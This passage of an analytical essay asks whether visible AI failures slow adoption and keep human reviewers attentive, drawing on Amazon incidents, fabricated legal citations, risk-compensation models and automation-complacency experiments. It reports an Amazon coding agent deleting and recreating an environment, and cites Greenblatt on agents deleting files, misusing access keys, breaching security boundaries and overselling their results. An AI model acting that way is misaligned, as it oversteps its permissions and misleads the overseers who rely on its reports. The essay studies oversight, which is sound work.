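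Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. The cost model predicts the same. If an uncaught error costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the insurance office keeps the clerk until the AI's error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer until it falls to 0.025%, or one file in 4,000.

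One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, which sells software for patient records. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals reason to be wary, but this one also shows that unreliability doesn't always slow adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found the problem.

Slow adoption can also have causes other than failure. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites research by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was handling only about 33%. Anthropic put the slow deployment down to legal constraints and institutional troubles. Reliability work would leave many of those obstacles in place, so it would remove less of the total friction than premise 1 might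 suggest. (Friction is anything that slows the use of AI or makes a person stop and check.)

Amazon is the best-documented example of a firm adding checks after a failure, though it disputes much of the story. In December 2025, its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, had an interruption that lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire. The report said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed access controls that somebody had set up wrongly, and said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning that a second person must review access to live systems.

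In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers checking out for six hours. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The newspaper also reported, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

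In the internal documents, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also described a broader measure that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of Amazon's retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that the measure was temporary and covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

If these reports are right, Amazon did roughly what the cost model recommends, adding checks where an uncaught error would cost it most. There is no sign that it delegated less to AI. Roytburg notes that the company planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. AI developers have paused training after failures by their own agents, but that is different from a customer deciding whether to keep buying AI.

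### Growth despite failures

Customers kept buying despite AI's failures. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with its growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annualised rate of about 80 times, when the company had planned for 10. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

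Growth on this scale shows that failures have not stopped adoption, but they may still have slowed it. AI systems became more capable over the same period, which would have raised demand even if every failure drove some customers away. Some of the growth may have come from users who delegated more because they saw fewer errors, as premise 1 predicts. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar firms that had different experiences of failure, or follow the same users before and after a serious failure.

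Developers' priorities hint at how much customers mind errors. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2, explained why chatbots don't show how confident they are: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." If customers left whenever they came across an invented fact, accuracy would drive adoption too. Sanders is hardly neutral, since he thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do. The article also said that unreliability continued to "cloud" adoption.

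### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are a better test, because they had a well-publicized warning about a specific failure and can check for it fairly easily. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate" other lawyers against doing the same. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

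By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, was keeping a public database of such cases. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. Among the American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. People representing themselves accounted for more, 885 of the 1,492 American entries.

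Some of these errors are easier to find than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 of them. Just over half were citations of cases that don't exist, which anyone can discover by looking them up. About a quarter misdescribed real cases, which someone can discover only by reading the judgment.

The totals don't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. More lawyers use AI than before, so that share could have fallen while the number of such filings rose. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented citations. Still, three years of publicity didn't stop people from filing them.

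Part of the explanation may be that the lawyer who skips the check often bears little of the loss. Among the entries for American lawyers that give a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000. Suppose that checking a brief costs $150 of a lawyer's time and catches every invented case, and that courts notice one invented case in ten. The expected penalty for filing a brief with an invented case is then $300, so checking pays for itself only if at least half of the lawyer's unchecked briefs would contain one. Damage to the lawyer's reputation, or a suspension, would make checking worthwhile at much lower rates. But the client can lose the case, the other side has to look for cases that don't exist, and judges complain that the problem distracts them from the merits.

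Some lawyers keep filing false citations from AI even after a court has caught them. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief didn't exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. After she warned him that using new technology didn't excuse him from verifying his cases, he filed a proposed reply that cited another nonexistent case. He had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she awarded nearly $39,000 in fees and costs against him.

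## Whether slower adoption is worth having

Suppose premise 1 is right and visible failures delay AI adoption by six months. If nobody does anything useful in those months, the same danger arrives later. The delay is worth more if people use the time to make AI safer, or if it is valuable in itself for people to keep doing the work.

### What the time could buy

Researchers could use a delay to find better ways to test and control AI, and governments could use it to pass laws and hire people who can enforce them. But slower adoption doesn't always give both groups more time. If hospitals put off using AI for six months while developers keep improving it at the same rate, the hospital regulator gains six months, but researchers trying to control the most capable models gain none. Those researchers gain time only if development slows too, perhaps because developers earn less money to spend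 on larger models.

Slow adoption can also delay AI regulation, because politicians tend to act on problems that they and their voters have noticed. Safety researchers disagreed about this in an early 2023 online discussion of whether the release of ChatGPT had done harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected regulation to become much harder because Microsoft and Google were both racing to build AI. Another participant replied that large companies often favour rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that a series of startling products might increase public support for regulation.

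A delay could also be worth having because it keeps people in jobs that give them influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. People would gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and other systems that run society. For example, a tax office can't easily enforce a rule that most of its human staff refuse to carry out, but it can if AI agents do the work.

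An agent too unreliable to replace staff would preserve that limit, but only until someone fixed the agent. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing the loss of influence will take much more than delay, including new research, international coordination and regulation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people lose influence to AI for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress sometimes stalls, people may keep their influence for longer anyway, so leaving a fault unrepaired adds little. If progress never stalls, the fault gives people only a little more time to respond.

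### Slower now, faster later

Christiano objected in 2023 that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, slowing progress at first but making it more abrupt later. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then realised their mistake all at once. Investment would also have started from a lower level, leaving more room for a sudden rise. He preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He compared slowing AI by making it less useful to lobbying for a more painful tax system so that the public will oppose new taxes.

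He also expected researchers to do most of their effective safety work once they could study systems that were close to being dangerous. A delay can therefore do harm even if it postpones the danger. Suppose holding back a repair adds six months to an early period, when 100 people work on safety, but takes three months from a later one, when 1,000 do. Dangerous AI arrives three months later, but safety research gains 50 person-years of work and loses 250.

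Adoption can also be abrupt. In the cost model, the insurance office stops reviewing its AI's work as soon as the error rate falls below 2.5%. If thousands of offices are waiting for the same repair, they may all stop reviewing in the same year, before anyone has seen how the AI behaves without review.

However, an overhang requires capability that people could be using but aren't. If an agent ruins one long task in five and nobody knows how to prevent it, a firm is right not to let it work alone. A large overhang is more likely when the fix is quick and cheap, as RLHF was for existing language models. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved slowly, which suggests that many of the failures that now deter firms are harder to fix.

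Christiano's reasoning about timing can also support delay today. He thought waking the public up to AI a week sooner did little harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. Many more people do that work today, and they have far more capable models to study, so by the same reasoning an extra week is worth more now. Even in 2023, he thought the overhang would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of the delay.

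### Repairs that would happen anyway

The failures that slow adoption most are the ones that drive customers away, so developers have the most reason to fix them. Christiano similarly thought that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, unless a cruder method worked equally well. If so, a researcher who refused to work on RLHF would have delayed its adoption very little.

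Habryka thought this argument conflicted with what researchers had told him, which was that their research on RLHF mattered because it might not otherwise happen. He also pointed out that, between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen, but that doing it early let researchers start sooner on harder problems.

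The two men also tried to estimate the delay. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion in total for 2023. Christiano found an increase of 2% to 5% plausible. He guessed that this extra investment would bring forward AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

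Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the investment it attracted would go directly into building AGI, and so would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF alone. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

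These were guesses made in early 2023, and nobody can check them. They also concern a whole product, and a developer who leaves a single fault in an existing chatbot would probably cause a much shorter delay than either man estimated for ChatGPT.

If a rival would make the repair anyway, it is hard to claim that one developer's restraint would gain much time, especially since that developer may lose customers to the rival. But this doesn't show that the developer should make the repair, because the rival's repair shrinks both B, the benefit of making it now, and L, the protection lost, and either could still be larger.

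### The people who bear the failures

Even if the public benefits from slower adoption, the failures that cause it harm some people who never agreed to the risk. Neither the patients whose sepsis Epic's tool missed nor the client who lost a trademark case over his lawyer's false citations had volunteered to make hospitals or lawyers more careful with AI. Ryan Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that agents given difficult tasks sometimes delete files, use access keys they shouldn't, or breach security boundaries. The files may belong to someone who had no part in the decision to use the agent.

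Defenders of delay can reply that the victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't have agreed to it either, and that there could be far more of them. If unrepaired failures kill 100 people during a delay, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion, the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 80 million. But nobody can measure so small a change. If Christiano is right about overhang, the delay might even raise the chance of catastrophe, on top of the 100 deaths.

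The argument as stated in the four premises gives no reason to preserve silent failures, so the objection has less force against it. Missed cases of sepsis did not make hospitals more careful until researchers discovered them. Leaving a failure alone is easiest to defend when the user notices it at once and is the only person harmed, as when the graduate student looked for an article that didn't exist. It is much harder to defend when people notice the failure only after it has hurt somebody else.

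### Capability and usefulness

Greenblatt's main objection is that an unreliable AI system has to be more capable than a reliable one to be equally useful. If a careful system delivers 90% of the useful work it is capable of and a sloppy one delivers 60%, then to deliver 54 units of work, the careful system needs a capability of 60 and the sloppy one needs 90. Greenblatt thinks the risk of scheming (an AI system hiding its real aims from its developers) and the damage the system could do depend mostly on its underlying capability, and less on how well developers have trained it to do its work properly. People who rely on the sloppy system therefore take on more danger for the same help.

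He also argues that sloppiness harms safety research more than research that makes AI more capable. His reason, which is close to Demski's, is that AI systems do worst on work that is hard to check, and much safety research is hard to check. Greenblatt finds that they often make their results look better than they are, and that they seem to barely try on the hardest conceptual questions.

He thinks the habit of overselling work currently harms safety research only modestly more than other research, but he expects the gap to grow as developers fix the failures that matter most commercially. He thinks the lack of effort on conceptual questions already harms safety research clearly more than other research.

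A difference of this kind could make a delay harmful. If sloppiness makes capabilities research take 10% longer and safety research 20% longer, two programmes that would both have finished in five years instead finish six months apart, capabilities after five and a half years and safety after six. During those six months, developers have the dangerous system but not the means of controlling it.

Both parts of the objection are persuasive about the failures Greenblatt describes, but many of those failures are silent, and the argument for useful failures does not apply to them. Visible failures also make AI less useful, but they usually occur in work that is easier to check.

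The comparison also assumes that people want a fixed amount of usefulness and will accept whatever capability provides it, but developers generally build the most capable system they can. If they would build a system with a capability of 90 either way, making it careful raises its useful output from 54 to 81 without reducing its capability. Customers then have more reason to buy it and to trust it with more.

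Greenblatt shares some of this worry. He thinks commercial success for AI companies is generally bad because it speeds up capabilities progress. He therefore suggests that safety researchers focus on making AI useful for conceptual research that is very hard to check, rather than on fixing everyday faults in software engineering. He also favours pressing companies to put less effort into raw capability and more into reducing sloppiness. But he isn't confident about this division of labour, because companies may neglect fixes that would serve their own commercial interests.

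### Risk compensation

People who get a safer machine may use it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives the classic example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The insurance office similarly responded to a better AI by dropping its reviewers, and twice as many errors got through.

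In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to competing AI companies in their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Several years later in this scenario, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

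In the model, each company chooses how much risk to accept. A riskier system performs better if it doesn't cause a disaster, so it gives the company a better chance of beating its rivals. A safety discovery lowers the risk at any given level of performance, but it also lets companies pursue higher performance at the same risk. The model also includes a performance boundary, beyond which further gains cost too much to be practical.

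For example, suppose a system with a performance of 10 carries a 10% risk of disaster, and one at the boundary, with a performance of 14, carries a 20% risk. A discovery halves both risks. If cautious companies were building systems at 10 and stay there, the risk falls to 5%. But each may fear that the others will move to 14, and if they all do, the risk goes back to 10%. Companies already at 14 can't go higher, so for them the discovery cuts the risk from 20% to 10%.

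The discovery does more good among reckless companies only because they were taking more risk to begin with. Both groups end up at 10%. Among the cautious companies, the discovery has led to better systems but has made nobody safer.

Companies may entirely offset a small discovery in this way, while a large enough one takes them to the boundary and then reduces risk. Total risk rises in the model only under two further assumptions, that the discovery makes systems safer at every level of performance and that the winner of the competition depends on performance through a particular mathematical formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the boundary, which would let even companies that had reached it compensate to some extent.

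A company can also respond to other people's safety research by doing less of its own, which Trammell calls crowding out. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the related choice of how competitors divide their spending between safety, which affects the chance of disaster, and performance, which affects how well they compete.

### When a safety gain backfires

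Trammell shows that total risk can rise even without competition. In his model, a single developer chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys, and S is the amount of safety work others have done. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without AI, and catastrophe at zero.

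The developer chooses how much capability, C, to deploy, given an amount of safety work, S. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and k is the value of life without AI, with catastrophe valued at zero. The developer maximises (C + k)e^(−C/S) by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is less than k. Safety work makes each unit of capability less risky, and the developer responds by deploying more capability. If k is zero, these two effects cancel and the chance of survival is about 37% for any amount of safety work. If k is above zero, more safety work lowers the chance of survival once the developer starts deploying.

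That result assumes that extra capability is always valuable. If the developer wants no more capability beyond some point, further safety work can't lead to riskier deployment. The table uses k = 1 and compares unlimited capability with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability deployed, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Capability deployed, limit of 3 | Chance of survival, limit of 3 |
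|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, safety work first makes things worse and then better. Trammell thinks air travel followed this pattern. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so few people would fly that there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

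The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for AI. Trammell says he doesn't know whether risk compensation is large or small for AI. He also notes that people who measure the effects of safety improvements in other fields usually find some reduction in risk, partly because users take time to change their behaviour.

The model's result is bleaker for the kind of repair in premise 4, which removes visible failures but leaves the danger unchanged. If the real level of safety work stays at 2 but the developer, impressed by the system's better behaviour, believes it has risen to 4, the developer raises capability from 1 to 3 and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. It would have been 47% if safety had really risen to 4. Trammell suggests that RLHF may be a real example of compensation, because it makes AI more reliable and may have made some developers comfortable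 releasing more capable models.

This matters only if fear of disaster is holding developers back. A commenter on Trammell's post argued that developers were showing no meaningful restraint, so safety work was simply good because there was no restraint for it to relax. Trammell largely agreed about the AI of 2024, but expected restraint to grow as systems became more powerful and dangerous. Developers have recently paused training after failures by their own agents, which suggests that restraint has begun to grow. Competition doesn't necessarily remove that restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states. The state that is behind holds back a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or that state isn't very capable.

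If restraint is growing, it matters more which systems a repair makes safer. Other things being equal, Trammell advises favouring work that makes a moderately capable system safer when its developer was going to deploy it anyway. Work that mainly makes a more powerful system safer may lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back out of fear.

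## Whether failures keep people attentive

According to premise 2, visible failures keep people checking an AI system's work and keep them able to take over when something goes wrong. People can be present without doing the first or being capable of the second. A manager who approves 40 of an agent's expense claims in five minutes takes part in every decision but has probably checked none of them. The useful measure is how many of the wrong claims the manager would catch.

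Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. One said that people who use coding agents know what the end result should be and don't care which commands the agent runs to get there. Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A third had almost the same experience as the graduate student looking for articles on medieval land law. An AI system cited an article that didn't exist, and the discovery "snapped me out of it". That is what premise 2 predicts, but the account doesn't include how long the person stayed alert or whether the extra care caught anything.

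### Watching machines that usually work

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But she cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. An operator who has only ever watched the plant may cope less well than one who used to run it by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

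Under Premise 2, if reliable machines dull attention and skill, unreliable ones should preserve both. Automation complacency is the decline in people's monitoring of a machine that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures.

In one study, 40 people used a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the computer missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to notice and correct. For some participants, the share of faults that the computer caught stayed constant. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant computer were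 much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute period contained 16 faults, of which the computer caught 14 when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so participants could find the fault only by watching the pointers. After the first 40 minutes, participants whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability still caught few.

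Among the people whose computer had constant reliability, half had one that missed two faults in every period and half had one that missed seven. The two halves were about equally good at catching the misses. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the result counts against the simplest version of premise 2, in which more failures mean more attention. People stayed alert when the computer's reliability changed, but not when it was constant, even at seven misses per period.

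An agent that fails at random on one in eight tasks, month after month, resembles the constant computer because its failure rate is steady, even though the individual failures are unpredictable. An agent that works well one week and badly the next, after an update, is more like the changing computer.

If a participant did not respond to a fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds, and the participant received no message about it. People who had stopped looking therefore had little reason to think they were missing anything.

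In the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no faults, which tested whether people could take over. Those who had worked with the constant computer improved but never caught up with the others. This supports the part of premise 2 about taking over, although the test came after only two hours in a laboratory.

Workload also mattered. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people do nothing except watch the gauges, the participants caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. People became complacent only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Most people who use agents are in that position, because they delegate a task in order to do something else. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

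In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of how much of a job a machine does, rather than how reliably it does it. As machines did more, people performed better and had less work in normal conditions, but they coped worse when the machine failed. This harm was most likely once machines moved from analysing information to choosing an action. An office makes that change when it goes from asking AI to summarise insurance claims to letting an agent decide which ones to pay.

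### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tested whether people try harder when their AI is worse. The study starts from a simple model in which a person can either follow the AI or make the effort to check a case and be sure of the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1, checking is worthwhile whenever the AI has less than a 90% chance of being right. If the AI has an 85% chance, the person checks and gets the case right. If a better AI has a 95% chance, the person follows it and is wrong one time in 20, so the better AI leads to less accurate decisions.

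For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications for a software engineering post and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

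Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the other three received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Their instructions stated roughly how accurate the AI was. Everyone did the first 4 applications alone and the next 8 with whatever help their group received, learning after each decision whether it was correct. Only the last 32 applications counted toward the results, and the recruiters got no feedback on those. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

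Each figure in the table is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that kind of advice. The score in the last column combines the recruiter's decision and their confidence in it, so a confident mistake is penalized more than a hesitant one.

| AI advice | Seconds per application | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
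| None | 20.2 | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Right 75% of the time | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Right 85% of the time | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they didn't open significantly more sections of each application.

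The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The two groups differ by one percentage point in correct decisions, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the quality of the AI made no difference (p = 0.52). They differ by 0.21 points in the score, which is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Since the score includes confidence, recruiters with the worse AI may have judged their own certainty better without making better decisions.

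Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters with the better AI scored lower because they followed it more often. But the estimate is essentially the gap in scores divided by the gap in how often the two groups followed the AI, so it isn't independent evidence.

The study supports premise 2 on effort, but it gives little reason to prefer the worse AI. The 85% AI would have been right more often on its own than any recruiter group except the one with perfect advice. Recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled its good advice more often than they corrected its mistakes. Even the recruiters with perfect advice, who had been told it was more than 99% accurate, overruled it about 15% of the time.

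It is also unclear whether failures caused the extra effort. The recruiters knew the AI's accuracy from their instructions, and that alone could have made them careful. The extra effort also declined over time. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than recruiters without AI on the first 16 applications that counted, and 7.8 seconds longer on the last 16. Their accuracy held up, but the whole job took only about an hour.

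The 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by only 0.4 points among the rest.

Dell'Acqua's 2022 study apparently hasn't appeared in a journal. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a Management Science article that cites work from as late as September 2025, still lists it as a working paper, as does D3, a research institute at Harvard.

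In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the same effect in fact-checking and found a weaker one. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true, then gave their own, and could look the subject up online. The researchers recorded how long people took, whether they clicked the search link and whether they reported using an outside source. People made less effort when the AI was confident.

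But the loss of effort in the experiment was small enough that people still did better with precise figures than with vaguer advice. Suppose the AI gives half of a set of statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half 90%. If people see those exact figures, they might classify 65% of the first half and 85% of the second correctly, an average of 75%. If they see only the overall figure of 70% for every statement, they might get 72% right. Vaguer advice would be better only if the 90% figures reduced people's effort so much that their accuracy on those statements fell below 79%.

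Agarwal and colleagues also found that when the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI alone because they gave too much weight to their own information. The best arrangement left those cases to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones. With GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment, this beat full automation. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two years later, involving people would barely improve accuracy. In a task like this, lapses in people's attention matter less as the AI improves.

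### Programmers supervising an agent

In their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues had people supervise an agent and measured how they behaved straight after a visible failure. The experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers did neither of these things. Each of the 36 participants asked a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly, in an order that varied between participants.

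The code had to pass some automatic tests before a participant could move on. In the visible failures, the code failed these tests and a comment explained why. Code with silent defects passed them, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

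Few participants simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required tests, such as running the code or questioning the agent. The researchers traced how far the checking got:

| Stage of checking | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something the task made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
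| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop-off came early, because many people only reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero, but a participant had to think of that test. Five participants produced output that exposed a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

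People who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Those who caught it also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting prompts and approvals could easily reward people who miss defects over those who catch them.

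The researchers then looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful on later tasks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers suggest that visible failures restore attention only briefly. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people had the correct task in between.

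Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Fading alertness alone can't explain why they later caught only 9%, because that would return them to about 39%. Chance or harder tasks might explain the further drop, although the gap between 50% and 9% remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The visible failure might have raised the rate from 39% to 50%, but with so few cases that increase could easily be chance. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

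Participants improved more between rounds. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, so many learned that code they had trusted was wrong. They caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, then suspected "a trap in the questions". Practice could explain some of the improvement. Learning about a silent failure may still have made participants more attentive than seeing a visible one did, though outside a laboratory someone has to find the silent failure first.

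### When attention isn't enough

An attentive person may still be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and people recruited online on questions ranging from advanced science to spotting deception. The model got 31.1% of the questions wrong. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and people working without it were right. So even if people had known exactly when to overrule the model, their own answers would have corrected only about 29% of its errors (8.9/31.1).

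The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions and became little better at rejecting false ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, but less so when it showed only the evidence it had found.

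People may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. Another, in the main study, said that AI often helped them finish work without helping them learn. These remarks aren't measurements, but if the gap between beginners and advanced programmers is close to as large as it looked in that study, people who lose their skill or never acquire it will miss many more errors, however hard they look.

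Visible failures preserve skill only if people respond by doing some of the work themselves. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 200 jobs a year and does by hand any job it visibly fails. If the agent fails one job in five, she does 40 by hand. If it fails one in 100, she does two, which is hardly enough to stay in practice. But many people respond to a failure by telling the agent to try again, which gives them almost no practice at any failure rate.

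### The arithmetic of attention

In the insurance office, the AI's error rate (q) was 5% and the reviewer caught 80% of the errors (d), so 1% of files, or q(1 − d), had an uncaught error. The office either paid for review or dropped it, but attention usually fades gradually. The question is how far people can relax before a better AI leaves more errors uncaught than the old one did.

If the new error rate is q, fewer errors slip through only if q(1 − d) is below 1%, which means d must be above 1 − 1%/q. If q is 2%, people must still catch more than half of the errors. As before, they can safely stop checking only if q is below 1%.

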